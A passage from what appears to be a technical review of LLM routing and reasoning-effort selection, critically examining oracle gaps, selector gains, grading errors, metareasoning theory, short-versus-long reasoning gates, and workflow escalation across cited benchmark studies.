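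But the 93% isn't the share of the gap that a selector could gain. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will usually pass the majority vote, so the question counts as fully solved in the oracle's score, but a selector that picks this model will still fail 40% of the time. Repeating the runs also doesn't reveal when a model is guessing the same correct letter every time.

Luck can explain most of the gap in a pool of nearly identical models. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five copies of one vision-language model, changing only the random seed, and collected 16 answers per problem from each copy on 240 geometry problems from Geometry3K. They counted a problem as solved by a copy if at least two of its 16 answers were right (a success-rate threshold of 10%). The oracle's solve rate was 11.3 percentage points higher than the best copy's.

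To see how much of this gap could be chance, Cakiroglu and colleagues pooled the 80 results for each problem and split them at random into five groups of 16, as if five identical models had produced them. The oracle gap among these random groups averaged 9.6 points, and the remaining 1.7 points of the measured gap weren't statistically significant. When they collected 64 new answers per copy, the measured gap fell to 5.8 points and the gap among random groups fell to 4.7. When they chose a copy for each problem using half of the original answers and scored it on the other half, the gap was 2.0 points.

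The copies disagreed on 23.3% of the problems. On these, three selectors that read the problem text picked a successful copy 48.2%, 50.0% and 58.9% of the time, against a break-even rate of 51.8%. They changed the share of problems solved by −0.8, −0.4 and +1.7 points, none distinguishable from zero.

In simulations with a true gap of about 5 points, the reshuffling test detected the gap only half the time. Selectors also can't always exploit a real difference. When Cakiroglu and colleagues combined the five copies with five copies of a smaller model, a version of the test that accounts for overall quality differences detected specialisation, but the selectors still gained nothing. A selector did recover 7.9 of the 14.6 points in an artificial pool where a visible feature of the problem showed which copy was the specialist.

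### What the question alone can reveal

Shihab and colleagues separate what a pool can do from what a selector can know. Let Rₘ be 1 if option m answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, let E stand for an average over questions, and let Z be the information that the selector sees, such as the question's topic. Three accuracies follow:

- oracle: E[maxₘ Rₘ]
- best possible selector that sees only Z: E[maxₘ E(Rₘ | Z)]
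- trained selector r: E[R with m = r(Z)]

The oracle takes the maximum after seeing the results. The best possible selector first averages each option's results over all questions with the same Z and then takes the maximum. Subtracting the accuracy of the best fixed option from each line gives three kinds of gain.

Suppose half of the questions are about chemistry and half about law. Model A solves 70% of the chemistry questions and 40% of the law questions, while model B solves 50% and 60%. Both average 55%. If their successes are independent within each topic, the oracle reaches 80.5%. A selector that uses only the topic can reach at most 65%, by choosing A for chemistry and B for law. A trained selector that misclassifies the topic of one question in ten reaches 63%. These are gains of 25.5, 10 and 8 points over either model alone, so the trained selector recovers less than a third of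 the oracle gap but 80% of the gain possible from the topic alone.

The second kind of gain is hard to measure when the selector sees the whole question. If the models' answers are partly random, the best possible selector's accuracy is the average of Chen's best single commitments. If the models always give the same answer to the same question, the best possible selector matches the oracle. But that selector would have to know how each model responds to each exact wording, which no realistic training set could teach it. Shihab and colleagues define this middle quantity but give a method for estimating it only when Z, such as a topic label, has a few possible values.

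They measured the other two gains with eight small models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which answered without randomness. The best of the trained selectors was a text encoder that predicts each model's chance of success.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best fixed model | Oracle | Oracle gap | Gain of best trained selector | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 300 | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | 14.4% |
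| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 300 | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 points | 2.6 points | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 200 | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 points | 1.5 points | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 300 | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 points | 2.3 points | 7.6% |

The gains are four, eight, three and seven questions. Shihab and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals that account for choosing the best model and the best selector on the same questions. On all four benchmarks, the interval for the oracle gap stayed above zero, while the interval for the best selector's gain started at zero.

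The oracle gaps probably include many lucky guesses. ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU have four answer options here, so if eight models guessed independently, at least one would be right 90% of the time. Since the models ran without randomness, a second run would produce the same lucky guesses. Guessing can't explain the 20-point gap on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number.

### How much of the gap is task type

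A selector can usually recognise the type of task from the wording, so any part of the gap that comes from task type should be the easiest to recover. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) finds that this part is large. Lee gave 294 questions to 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions cover seven task types, such as mathematics, coding and tool calls, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice with identical settings at temperature zero, but 221 of the 4,116 results (5.37%) still changed between right and wrong. To limit this effect, Lee counted a model as solving a question only if it was right both times.

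| Selector | Questions solved, of 294 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 for everything | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

The oracle solves 29 questions that Claude Opus 5 doesn't, and a fixed table that assigns one model to each task type solves 21 of them. Seven of the remaining eight are coding tasks. A cheaper version of the table solved 262 questions for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 when Claude Opus 5 answered everything.

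Lee chose the table and scored it on the same 294 questions, with no held-out test. These are only 98 distinct questions, each in three languages. Each task type has 14 distinct questions, and Lee picked the best of 14 models on them. The 21 improvements could come from as few as seven distinct questions.

As a rough calculation, suppose all 14 models had the same true accuracy of 80% on every task type, and their errors were independent. By luck, the best score would be about 90% on 42 questions and about 84% on all 294. A table that picked the best model for each task type would then appear to gain about 6 points, even though no model specialised. Lee's table gained 7.1 points. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces this effect, but using three translations of each question increases it. The measured gain is therefore weak evidence that the table would do as well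 on new questions.

Task type matters less in other pools. In the model-routing benchmark of Li and colleagues, choosing the best model for each dataset closed about 22% of the oracle gap in the pool of 20 small models and 16% in the pool of 13 larger ones. Those choices used the test results, so the true shares may be lower. Lu and colleagues grouped test questions by subject and still found the best router 6.5 points below the oracle on mathematics and 15.6 points below it on reading and question answering. Lee's task types are narrower, since each is a single dataset.

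Lee argues that the six questions left over by the most detailed table, 2.0% of the total, are too few to distinguish from the 5.37% of results that changed on the second run. As Lee acknowledges, the first percentage is a share of questions, while the second is a share of all the models' individual results. Changes in individual results also partly cancel out in a model's total. For example, Claude Opus 5 lost four questions and gained seven on the second run, so its score moved only from 249 to 252. Still, six questions are too few to train or test a selector.

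### Grading errors

Wrong answers that the grader marks as correct also raise the oracle's score. If a grader accepts 3% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, a question that all ten options get wrong has a 26% chance of counting as solved. The gap can also widen when the grader rejects correct answers, as probably happened with Gemini-3-Flash in the comparison of six strategies.

Garg and Sagtani graded four sizes of Gemma 4 both with a language model as judge and by checking whether the chosen letter matched the answer key. The table compares the smallest and largest models.

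| Benchmark | Grading | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain from using the largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU | answer key | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA | judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA | answer key | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

The judge understates the larger model's value by 13 points on MMLU and overstates it by about 10 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On MedQA it gave full marks to some confident, well-organised answers that ended with the wrong letter. Length limits also cut off 65% of the MMLU replies and 57% of the MedQA ones, often before the model had given a letter.

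The answer-key figures exclude replies from which Garg and Sagtani couldn't extract a letter. On MMLU, these were 12.4% of the smallest model's replies and 5.4% of the largest model's. If these replies counted as wrong, the gain on MMLU would be about 31 points.

Garg and Sagtani conclude that grading errors inflate the share of questions that no model can solve. Their MedQA figures suggest the opposite, with 3.0% of questions unsolved according to the judge and about 16.7% according to the answer key. But the 16.7% is the largest model's error rate, and a smaller model may have solved some of the questions it missed, so the share that no model solved is probably lower.

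Even automatic graders disagree. Chen scored the same GPQA answers with three different programs and got premiums of 5.1, 5.7 and 6.6 points.

### Strong reasoning models

When one model already solves nearly every problem, both the premium and the gain from selection are small. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) collected 30 answers to each MATH-500 problem from three models. Two were NVIDIA reasoning models, Nemotron Nano (9 billion parameters) and Nemotron Super (49 billion), and each got 96.1% of its answers right. The third, Llama-3.3-70B, got 76.2% right.

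| Selector | MATH-500 accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Always Nano | 96.1% |
| Best single commitment for each problem | 97.4% |
| Union of one answer from each model | 98.0% |
| Union of three answers from Nano | 98.0% |

Knowing the success rates perfectly would add 1.3 points, or about six problems, to the accuracy of always using Nano. That estimate is probably a little high, because picking the highest of several estimated success rates favours those raised by chance. The premium adds another 0.6 points. Chen's earlier study of 11 small models found 3.54 points on the same problems, but the settings and pool size also changed, so the stronger models may not account for all of the decrease.

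An oracle that used one answer per model would have scored between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which of the 30 answers Chen had kept. That 1.2-point range is almost as large as the whole gain from perfect selection.

Asking Nano three times did as well as asking each of the three models once, provided that a selector picks out the correct answer. At least in this pool, then, the union's lead over the best single commitment does not require differences between models. The test used MATH-500, which leaves little room for improvement, and Chen did not repeat it on GPQA, where the lead had been largest.

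### From models to strategies

All of these experiments used pools of models, so they only suggest what to expect from pools of strategies. Random variation between runs should affect strategy pools too, and it could matter more among strategies that differ only in their prompts. Because those strategies share one model's knowledge, a pool of them may behave more like the five copies tested on Geometry3K than like nine models from different developers.

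Suppose that on 20% of the questions, each of five strategies succeeds half the time, independently of the others. An oracle would score 97% on these questions, while any selector that chooses before seeing the results would average 50%. That alone would create an overall oracle gap of about 9 points, even if every strategy were equally good on every question. Zhou and colleagues measured a gap of about 12 points for GPT-5, using one run per strategy. A useful control would run the best fixed strategy as many times as there are strategies in the pool, count a question as solved if any run succeeds, and compare the result with the oracle's. If the two were close, the pool would offer little beyond repeated attempts.

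Access to tools creates differences between strategies that luck can't explain. A model without search has almost no chance of reporting an event that happened after its training, however many times it runs. If only one strategy in the pool can search, the premium on such a question is close to zero, and a selector could obtain the oracle's advantage. GPT-5 scores 44 points higher on GAIA with ReAct than with direct answering, far more than chance would produce. The wording of a question often shows that it needs recent information or a file, so a selector can learn to recognize such questions.

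The effect of choosing a strategy is harder to isolate when all the strategies have search. ReAct and plan-then-execute did almost equally well on GAIA with GPT-5, and each attempt depends on which pages the search returns. When one succeeds and the other fails, we can't tell from a single run of each whether the strategy or the search results made the difference.

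## Deciding how long to think and changing strategy midway

A selector that chooses a strategy before the model starts can use only the question. Once the model is working, the selector can also use evidence such as a crashed program, a search that found nothing, or two conflicting lines of reasoning. But examining this evidence takes computation, and each extra decision can be wrong. The theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, addresses this trade-off.

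### The value of one more computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the central idea in 1991. A computation is useful only if it leads to a better decision, so its value is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ′ E(U(a′) | b′) − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c).

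Here b is the system's current belief, b′ is its belief after computation c, and U(a) is the utility of action a. The outer average is over the beliefs that the computation might produce. The system should run the computation with the highest value, and stop and act when none has a positive value.

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to answer A and 40% to answer B, and a right answer is worth 1. Running a check reduces the payoff by 0.05. Half the time the check will raise the probability of A to 90%, and half the time it will lower it to 30%, which makes B the better answer at 70%. After the check, the model will be right 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80% of the time, compared with 60% now. The net gain from the check is therefore 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

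Now suppose the check has raised the probability that A is correct to 90%, and another check would move it to either 95% or 85%. The model would answer A in both cases, so the expected gain is zero and the value of checking again is −0.05. It should stop, even though it's still unsure.

The rule looks only one computation ahead, so it can miss two checks that are useless separately but would overturn an answer together. Planning whole sequences of computations avoids this mistake but takes a lot of computing. According to *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, a founder of the theory eventually abandoned it for this reason.

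De Sabbata and colleagues trained language models with a reward that weighs the benefit of a chain of thought against its length. The reward is the increase in the log-probability of the right answer, minus 0.1 times the logarithm of the chain's length in tokens. If a 100-token chain raises the model's chance of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the reward is 1.39 − 0.46 = 0.93. If the chain raises it from 90% to 95%, the reward is 0.05 − 0.46 = −0.41.

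For each training question, the model wrote four chains, and training kept the correct one with the highest reward. On three small models, this cut the number of generated tokens by 20% to 27% compared with STaR, a similar method that rewards only correctness, while accuracy stayed about the same. For every question the model can solve, training keeps one chain, even if its reward is negative. The method therefore mostly teaches the model to write shorter chains and doesn't give it the option of writing none.

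### How people choose a strategy

Psychologists have used the same theory to explain how people choose a way to solve a problem. *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) proposes that people learn from experience to predict how well each strategy will work on a given kind of problem and how much effort it will take, then use the one with the best balance of the two. The trained selectors described earlier choose in much the same way.

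Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) treated choosing an algorithm as a special case of metareasoning in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*. Their method chose between sorting algorithms better than existing selectors did. They then used the same model to predict which mental strategies people would use. In an experiment, people quickly learned to choose adaptively, and their choices fitted the model but not earlier theories of strategy selection.

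### Strategy shifts in language models

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether language models also change strategy as problems grow. Each problem lists 3 to 16 on-or-off variables and the results of several trials. Two of the variables determine the result through a known logical rule, and the model has to find them.

A model looking for the two variables that determine an outcome can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that a trial rules out. How well elimination works depends on the rule. With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs. A positive trial with eight variables on leaves 28 of them if the rule is "both must be on", but 64 if the rule is "exactly one must be on" (XOR).

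Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next-Thinking, and to two related models without reasoning training. None of the models was told which strategy to use, but all four mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and moved towards elimination as the number grew. On XOR and its opposite, XNOR, the DeepSeek models shifted less, and the Qwen models hardly ever used elimination.

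Hu and colleagues conclude that models learn to save computation without being rewarded for it. They have good evidence that models change strategy, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion. The number of pairs and trials explained only a modest part of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Another language model labelled the strategies, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test cases. The experiment didn't have a model solve the same problem with both strategies, so it can't show that the strategy a model switched to took less computation or was more accurate for that model.

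### A short answer or long reasoning

The simplest choice of effort is between answering at once and reasoning at length. Many open models can do both. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, train a model to make this choice with the first token it writes. Their method, Root-token Policy Optimization (RPO), works as follows:

1. The model answers mathematics problems in both modes. The training keeps about 20,000 correct answers per mode and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it can produce either format. The first token after the marker that opens the reasoning decides the mode. A single line break starts long reasoning, and a double line break closes the reasoning block immediately.
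2. About 1,000 problems go into the next stage, half easy and half hard. Problems that the long mode solves less than a quarter of the time are left out.
3. For each problem, the model writes eight short and eight long answers. Each answer's reward is the number of correct answers in its group of eight.
4. The training compares each reward with the average for the same mode across all the problems in the batch.
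5. It then changes the probability of the first token only, and ignores the rest of the answer.

Suppose the short groups in a batch average four correct answers and the long groups average six, with the same spread. If both modes get eight correct answers on a problem, the short mode is further above its own average, so an undecided model moves towards answering briefly. If the short mode gets one and the long mode gets six, the short mode is below its average and the long mode is at its average, so the model moves towards reasoning.

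Kim and colleagues also multiply the short mode's reward by 17/16 to favour answers that use less compute. This can have almost no effect, because step 4 divides by the spread of the same rewards, which cancels any constant multiplier.

RPO's main advantage is that it takes little computation to train. The RPO paper estimates that, for a model with 8 billion parameters, training takes about 2% of the computation of AdaptThink, a method that trains on whole answers. AdaptThink was more accurate, though. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500, it solved 82.0% of the problems and used long reasoning for 23%, whereas RPO solved 77.6% and used it for 21%.

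The next table gives the average results for Qwen3-8B on MATH500 and two years of AIME.

| Selector | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Problems sent to long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always short | 43.4% | 3,308 | 0% |
| Always long | 78.6% | 11,970 | 100% |
| After step 1 | 63.8% | 9,467 | 57% |
| After RPO | 62.0% | 9,202 | 45% |

RPO used long reasoning more often on harder problems, choosing it for 25% of MATH500 and more than half of AIME. But it scored 16.6 points lower than always using long reasoning and saved only 23% of the tokens. Sending a random 68% of the problems to the original model's long mode and the rest to its short mode would use the same number of tokens and score about 67%. Most of the shortfall comes from AIME. Long reasoning raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 25% to 74%, so RPO should have used it for nearly all of them.

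On code and science questions, which weren't in the training data, the same model scored 45.4% on average, compared with 54.2% when it always used long reasoning. Results for other models differ widely. Qwen3-1.7B used long reasoning for about 95% of AIME problems, and Exaone4-1.2B used it for fewer than a quarter.

### The two errors of a gate

A gate like this can make two errors. It can answer briefly when only long reasoning would have succeeded, which Kim and colleagues call false-short, or reason at length when a short answer would have been enough, which they call false-long. With two modes, these are the same as under-escalation and over-escalation. The model answers briefly only if it gives the short mode's token a probability above an adjustable threshold, so lowering the threshold produces more short answers, with fewer false-long errors but more false-short ones.

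The effect shows in results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500:

| Threshold | Short answers: right, wrong | Long answers: right, wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always long | none | 418, 82 | 83.6% |
| 0.75 | 58, 4 | 361, 77 | 83.8% |
| 0.70 | 139, 16 | 272, 73 | 82.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 moved 93 problems from long reasoning to short answers. Long reasoning had solved 89 of these, and short answers solved 81. The change resulted in eight fewer correct answers, about one for every 12 long chains avoided. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on λ, the weight the operator gives to token use.

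Kim and colleagues describe a counterfactual check for finding which errors the gate caused. They rerun each incorrectly answered problem in the other mode. If the rerun succeeds, the gate caused the error, and if it fails, the model couldn't solve the problem in either mode. In one example, the short mode gave 11! as the number of ways to arrange the letters of MISSISSIPPI, while the long mode accounted for the repeated letters and correctly answered 34,650. In another, the long mode mistakenly used the formula for the sum of squares to add the numbers from 1 to 10, while the short mode correctly answered 55.

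Kim and colleagues' totals for this check can't be right, however. They report 4 false-short and 77 false-long errors at a threshold of 0.75, and 16 and 73 at 0.70, with no problem that both modes failed. That would mean a perfect gate could score 100% on MATH500 with a very small model, and they also print an example of a problem that both modes fail. The counts exactly match the numbers of wrong short and wrong long answers in the table above, so they are probably just wrong answers sorted by mode. Lowering the threshold added 12 wrong short answers and removed 4 wrong long ones, but it is unknown how many of these the gate caused.

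This undermines their conclusion that the gate errs mainly by reasoning too much. Their results for Qwen3-8B are more informative, because they ran both modes on every training problem. On 46% of the hard problems and 28% of the medium ones, only the long mode was correct, while only the short mode was correct on 2% and 4%. Reasoning at length when it isn't needed therefore mostly wastes tokens, whereas a short answer to a problem that needed reasoning is usually wrong.

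### The GPT-5 switch in ChatGPT

The best-known failure of such a gate occurred in ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 there on August 7, 2025, a router decided for each message whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model would reply. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the router had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber." He promised to adjust the router's decision rule, show users which model was replying, and make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand. Within a week, ChatGPT had a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking settings.

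Users could tell that quality had dropped but couldn't see why. Kim and colleagues call this kind of routing a black box, since outsiders can't inspect the rule or measure how often it errs. In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching from ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. People on those plans then got the fast model unless they chose the reasoning model.

With the flagship models that always reason, the only choice left is how much.

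### Dividing effort within an answer

One way to decide how long to think is to give each part of a problem its own token budget. In *Plan and Budget*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) model the uncertainty left in a sub-question after b tokens as c / b^β, so each extra token helps less than the one before. Here c is the initial uncertainty and β sets how quickly tokens reduce it. If β is the same for every sub-question, the best way to divide a fixed budget is to give each one tokens in proportion to c^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1, a sub-question that starts with four times the uncertainty of another gets twice the tokens, so a budget of 900 splits into 600 and 300.

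The working system doesn't estimate these quantities, because that would use up the tokens it is meant to save. A small model splits the question into sub-questions and rates their difficulty, and a fixed schedule gives more tokens to the early ones, where Lin and colleagues expect the most uncertainty. They report token savings of up to 39%. The system sets all the token budgets before the reasoning starts, so it can't adjust later ones based on what it finds in earlier steps.

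### Choosing each step as the answer develops

Several systems use intermediate results when choosing what to do next. Meta-Reasoner (2025) picks a move at each step, such as splitting the question into parts. It chooses with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which balances trying new options against reusing those that have worked. Extra model calls summarise the progress so far.

*Searching Meta Reasoning Skeleton to Guide LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and Yao, 2025) introduces AutoMR, in which the model can make seven moves: continue, reflect on earlier work, explore an alternative, decompose the problem, summarise, recall knowledge, or answer. The steps form a graph, so a new step can build on several earlier ones at once.

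Before each new step, a small neural network chooses a move to link each earlier step to the new one, or chooses no link. The language model then writes the new step using those moves. If the network chooses no links, the language model gives its final answer. The network's inputs are numbers the language model has already computed, so it needs no extra model calls. Training rewards the network when the final answer is right and leaves the language model unchanged.

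Zhang and colleagues tested AutoMR on two 3-billion-parameter models with a limit of 1,024 tokens per question. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B scored 36.8% with chain of thought and 50.2% with AutoMR, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.6% and 69.6%. Meta-Reasoner scored 44.4% with Llama and 65.4% with Qwen. Meta-Reasoning Prompting, which picks one method at the start and keeps it, scored 40.8% and 63.8%.

Meta-Reasoner did far worse in another comparison, *Chain of Mindset* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026), where it averaged 37.3% over six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 56.5% for direct answering. Its worst losses were on the two benchmarks with images, where it scored about 30% and direct answering scored 56% and 82%. Their version may have handled the images badly, but it also fell 20 points behind on AIME, which has no images. These step-by-step systems have many parts, and results evidently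 depend on who implements them.

Jiang and colleagues' own system, Chain of Mindset, needs no training. A controlling model plans the solution, calls one of four modes, reads the result and revises the plan:

- the spatial mode draws a picture or a chart;
- the convergent mode reasons carefully about one point;
- the divergent mode proposes two to five approaches and explores each in a separate call;
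- the algorithmic mode writes a Python program, runs it and repairs it if it crashes.

A filter called the context gate passes each mode only the relevant part of the history and returns a short summary to the controller.

With Qwen3-VL-32B, Chain of Mindset averaged 63.3%, compared with 58.3% for Meta-Reasoning Prompting, the best alternative. Four extra correct answers on the 30 AIME problems account for almost half of the 5-point lead. If every question counted equally, the lead would be between 3 and 4 points. Without its spatial mode, which uses a separate image generator, Chain of Mindset averaged 58.3%, so its lead depends on a tool that Meta-Reasoning Prompting didn't have. But a ReAct loop with the same image generator and Python interpreter scored 56.4%, so tools alone don't explain the result.

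One printed example shows how an error can enter midway. The question is how long the Sun's arms would be if the Sun were the head of a body. The spatial mode draws a person and finds that an arm is about 3.5 times the size of the head. The convergent mode then takes the "size" of a sphere to be its radius, and the algorithmic mode multiplies 3.5 by 696,340 to get 2,437,190 kilometres. But the 3.5 ratio is based on the head's height, which corresponds to the Sun's diameter, so the result should be about 4.9 million kilometres. The program multiplies correctly but uses the wrong size from the previous step. Answers to questions of this type need only the right order of magnitude, which hides the error.

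RouteGoT, from Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *RouteGoT*, makes a separate choice for each part of a problem. A large model first splits the question into as many as five subtasks. Three small networks then choose how to handle each one:

| Option | Model | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 4 billion parameters | answers in one step |
| Chain of thought | 8 billion parameters | reasons step by step |
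| Decompose | 30 billion parameters | splits the subtask again |

One network predicts each option's chance of success, a second predicts whether the subtask needs a low, medium or high budget, and a third combines the two predictions. A scheduler keeps total token use within the user's limit and reserves some tokens for the large model to write the final answer. The networks are trained on recorded outcomes of all three options on 20,000 whole questions, so they treat a subtask as if it were a small question.

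In the paper's tests, RouteGoT was on average 8.1 points more accurate than Adaptive Graph of Thoughts, which uses the large model for every part, and generated 79% fewer tokens. It also beat a stronger baseline, plain chain of thought with the 30-billion-parameter model, by about 6 points on average over seven scores. More than half of that gain came from the Game of 24, where RouteGoT scored 80% against 58%. Almost all the token savings over chain of thought came from crosswords. On the other five tasks, RouteGoT generated about 5% more tokens, although smaller models wrote many of them. Three of the tasks had only 100 test questions each.

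### What evidence gathered midway is worth

None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of choosing a strategy midway, because each system also changes the prompts, the tools or the models. AutoMR comes closest, since Zhang and colleagues tested versions that differ only in when the plan is made. One version uses the same plan for every question, another plans each question separately before the reasoning starts, and the full system chooses each move after seeing the steps so far.

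| Model and benchmark | Same plan for every question | Plan for each question, made in advance | Plan adapted at each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 37.2% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 60.2% | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Science | 37.3% | 45.7% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Science | 43.9% | 47.1% | 49.4% |

Fitting the plan to the question added 7.6 points on average, and adapting it midway added another 2.3. The smallest midway gain, 0.2 points, amounts to one problem. Intermediate evidence seems to help, but in this test most of the benefit came from planning based on the question alone.

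But changing strategy midway also requires more choices, whose errors compound when the answer depends on all of them, and passing information between steps can hurt performance. Without the context gate, which filters the history passed between steps, Chain of Mindset's average fell from 63.3% to 55.0%, slightly below direct answering, and it used 87% more tokens. The controller could still use all four modes and change its plan, but the unfiltered history evidently made it worse at doing so.

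The theory of metareasoning suggests that a midway decision is most likely to be worth the extra computation when new evidence could change the next step. A crashed program or an empty search result reliably provides such evidence, because it comes from outside the model and rules out the current approach. The model's assessment of what it has just written is weaker evidence, and a controller that uses it at every step runs many checks that change nothing.

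The gains may also shrink with stronger models. Zhang and colleagues tested AutoMR on Qwen3-8B, a newer model that can reason at length, with different token limits. AutoMR added 4.4 points on MATH-500 when the limit was 2,000 tokens (77.4% to 81.8%), but only 1.2 points at 128,000 tokens (91.0% to 92.2%). With enough tokens, a model probably reflects, backtracks and tries alternatives without a separate network to trigger these steps.

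## Checking, escalating and combining answers after a first choice

Running a strategy produces evidence that a selector reading only the question doesn't have, such as an answer, the model's confidence in it, and perhaps a failed test or a second, different answer. An operator can use this evidence to stop, try a stronger strategy, or choose among several answers. All of these options depend on recognising a wrong answer, and most take extra computation.

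### Four workflows on the same problems

In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory ran 4,181 competition mathematics problems through four workflows, all using the open model gpt-oss-120b. In the first, the model makes one attempt. In the second, it repeatedly corrects its own work. In the third, a planner, an executor and a reviewer divide the work. In the fourth, several agents share candidate solutions and deliberate.

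The table gives results for the 423 held-out test problems. The oracle picks the cheapest workflow that solved each problem, and the last two columns count how often a selector chose a cheaper or costlier workflow than the oracle did.

| Selector | Solved | Average tokens | Under-escalation | Over-escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always one attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 | 36.2% | 7.6% |
| Always self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 | 13.2% | 63.8% |
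| Always planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 | 4.3% | 86.8% |
| Always deliberation | 88.9% | 622,100 | 0% | 95.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b chooses | 73.8% | 71,300 | 18.0% | 33.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b chooses, with costs and examples in the prompt | 78.3% | 88,600 | 13.0% | 45.2% |
| Confidence gate | 78.0% | 45,000 | 13.7% | 42.1% |
| Oracle | 92.4% | 101,100 | 0% | 0% |

The confidence gate prompts the model, before it attempts the problem, to estimate its chance of succeeding in one attempt. If the estimate is 70 or more out of 100, the gate uses one attempt. If the estimate is lower or there is no usable reply, the gate uses self-correction. The gate never selects either of the two expensive workflows.

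The gate solved more problems than the model did when it chose among the workflows itself, and used 37% fewer tokens. The gate over-escalated more often, but its mistakes wasted fewer tokens because it never went beyond self-correction. It used 14,800 more tokens per problem than necessary, compared with 37,100 when the model chose.

But always using self-correction did almost as well as the gate, solving two more problems with 6% more tokens. Randomly choosing between one attempt and self-correction, using as many tokens as the gate, would solve about 76.5% of problems, so the gate's confidence signal accounted for about six more solved problems. Letting the model choose was less accurate and used more tokens than always using self-correction, with or without costs in the prompt.

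The oracle solved only 3.5 percentage points more of the problems than always deliberating, but it used a sixth of the tokens. Some of the over-escalation is also unavoidable for a selector that always tries something, because 7.6% of the problems were not solved by any workflow, and Yang and colleagues count any attempt at these as over-escalation.

### Predicting failure and predicting what will help

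In a separate test, Yang and colleagues showed gpt-oss-120b its answer from the single attempt and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They then used two standard measures to check how well this score predicted four outcomes.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC averages precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, over thresholds that flag few or many cases. Guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of positive cases, which is far below 0.5 when the outcome is rare.

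| Outcome to predict | Share of problems | AUROC | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The single attempt is wrong | 43.4% | 0.885 | 0.895 |
| The single attempt is wrong and another workflow is right | 36.0% | 0.854 | 0.768 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer are the cheapest that succeed | 8.8% | 0.726 | 0.167 |
| Only deliberation succeeds | 4.2% | 0.764 | 0.104 |

The drop in AUPRC from 0.895 to 0.104 exaggerates the decline because the last two outcomes are rare. Both scores are still about twice what guessing would give. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare the outcome is, also falls, so the loss of information is real but smaller than the drop in AUPRC. The low precision still matters in practice. If one in six flagged problems needs the planner workflow, the operator runs it six times, using about 2.4 million tokens, for each problem that the workflows using fewer tokens would have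 missed.

Predicting failure is easier than predicting which workflow will help, because failure concerns one answer that the model can inspect, while choosing a workflow also requires knowing how the others would behave. Low confidence also fits several remedies equally well. Of the 104 problems to which the model gave a confidence between 20 and 40 before answering, one attempt was enough for 22%. Self-correction was the successful workflow that used the least compute for 40%, the planner workflow for 13% and deliberation for 12%. Nothing worked for 14%. At a confidence of 80 or more, one attempt was enough for 97%.

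Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, draw the same distinction between a small and a large model. Escalation helps mainly with questions of medium difficulty, as the Rasch model predicts, so ranking questions by difficulty puts the wrong ones at the top. On GSM8K, ranking questions by the number of steps in the reference solution gave an AUROC of 0.522 for predicting whether escalation would help, which is close to chance.

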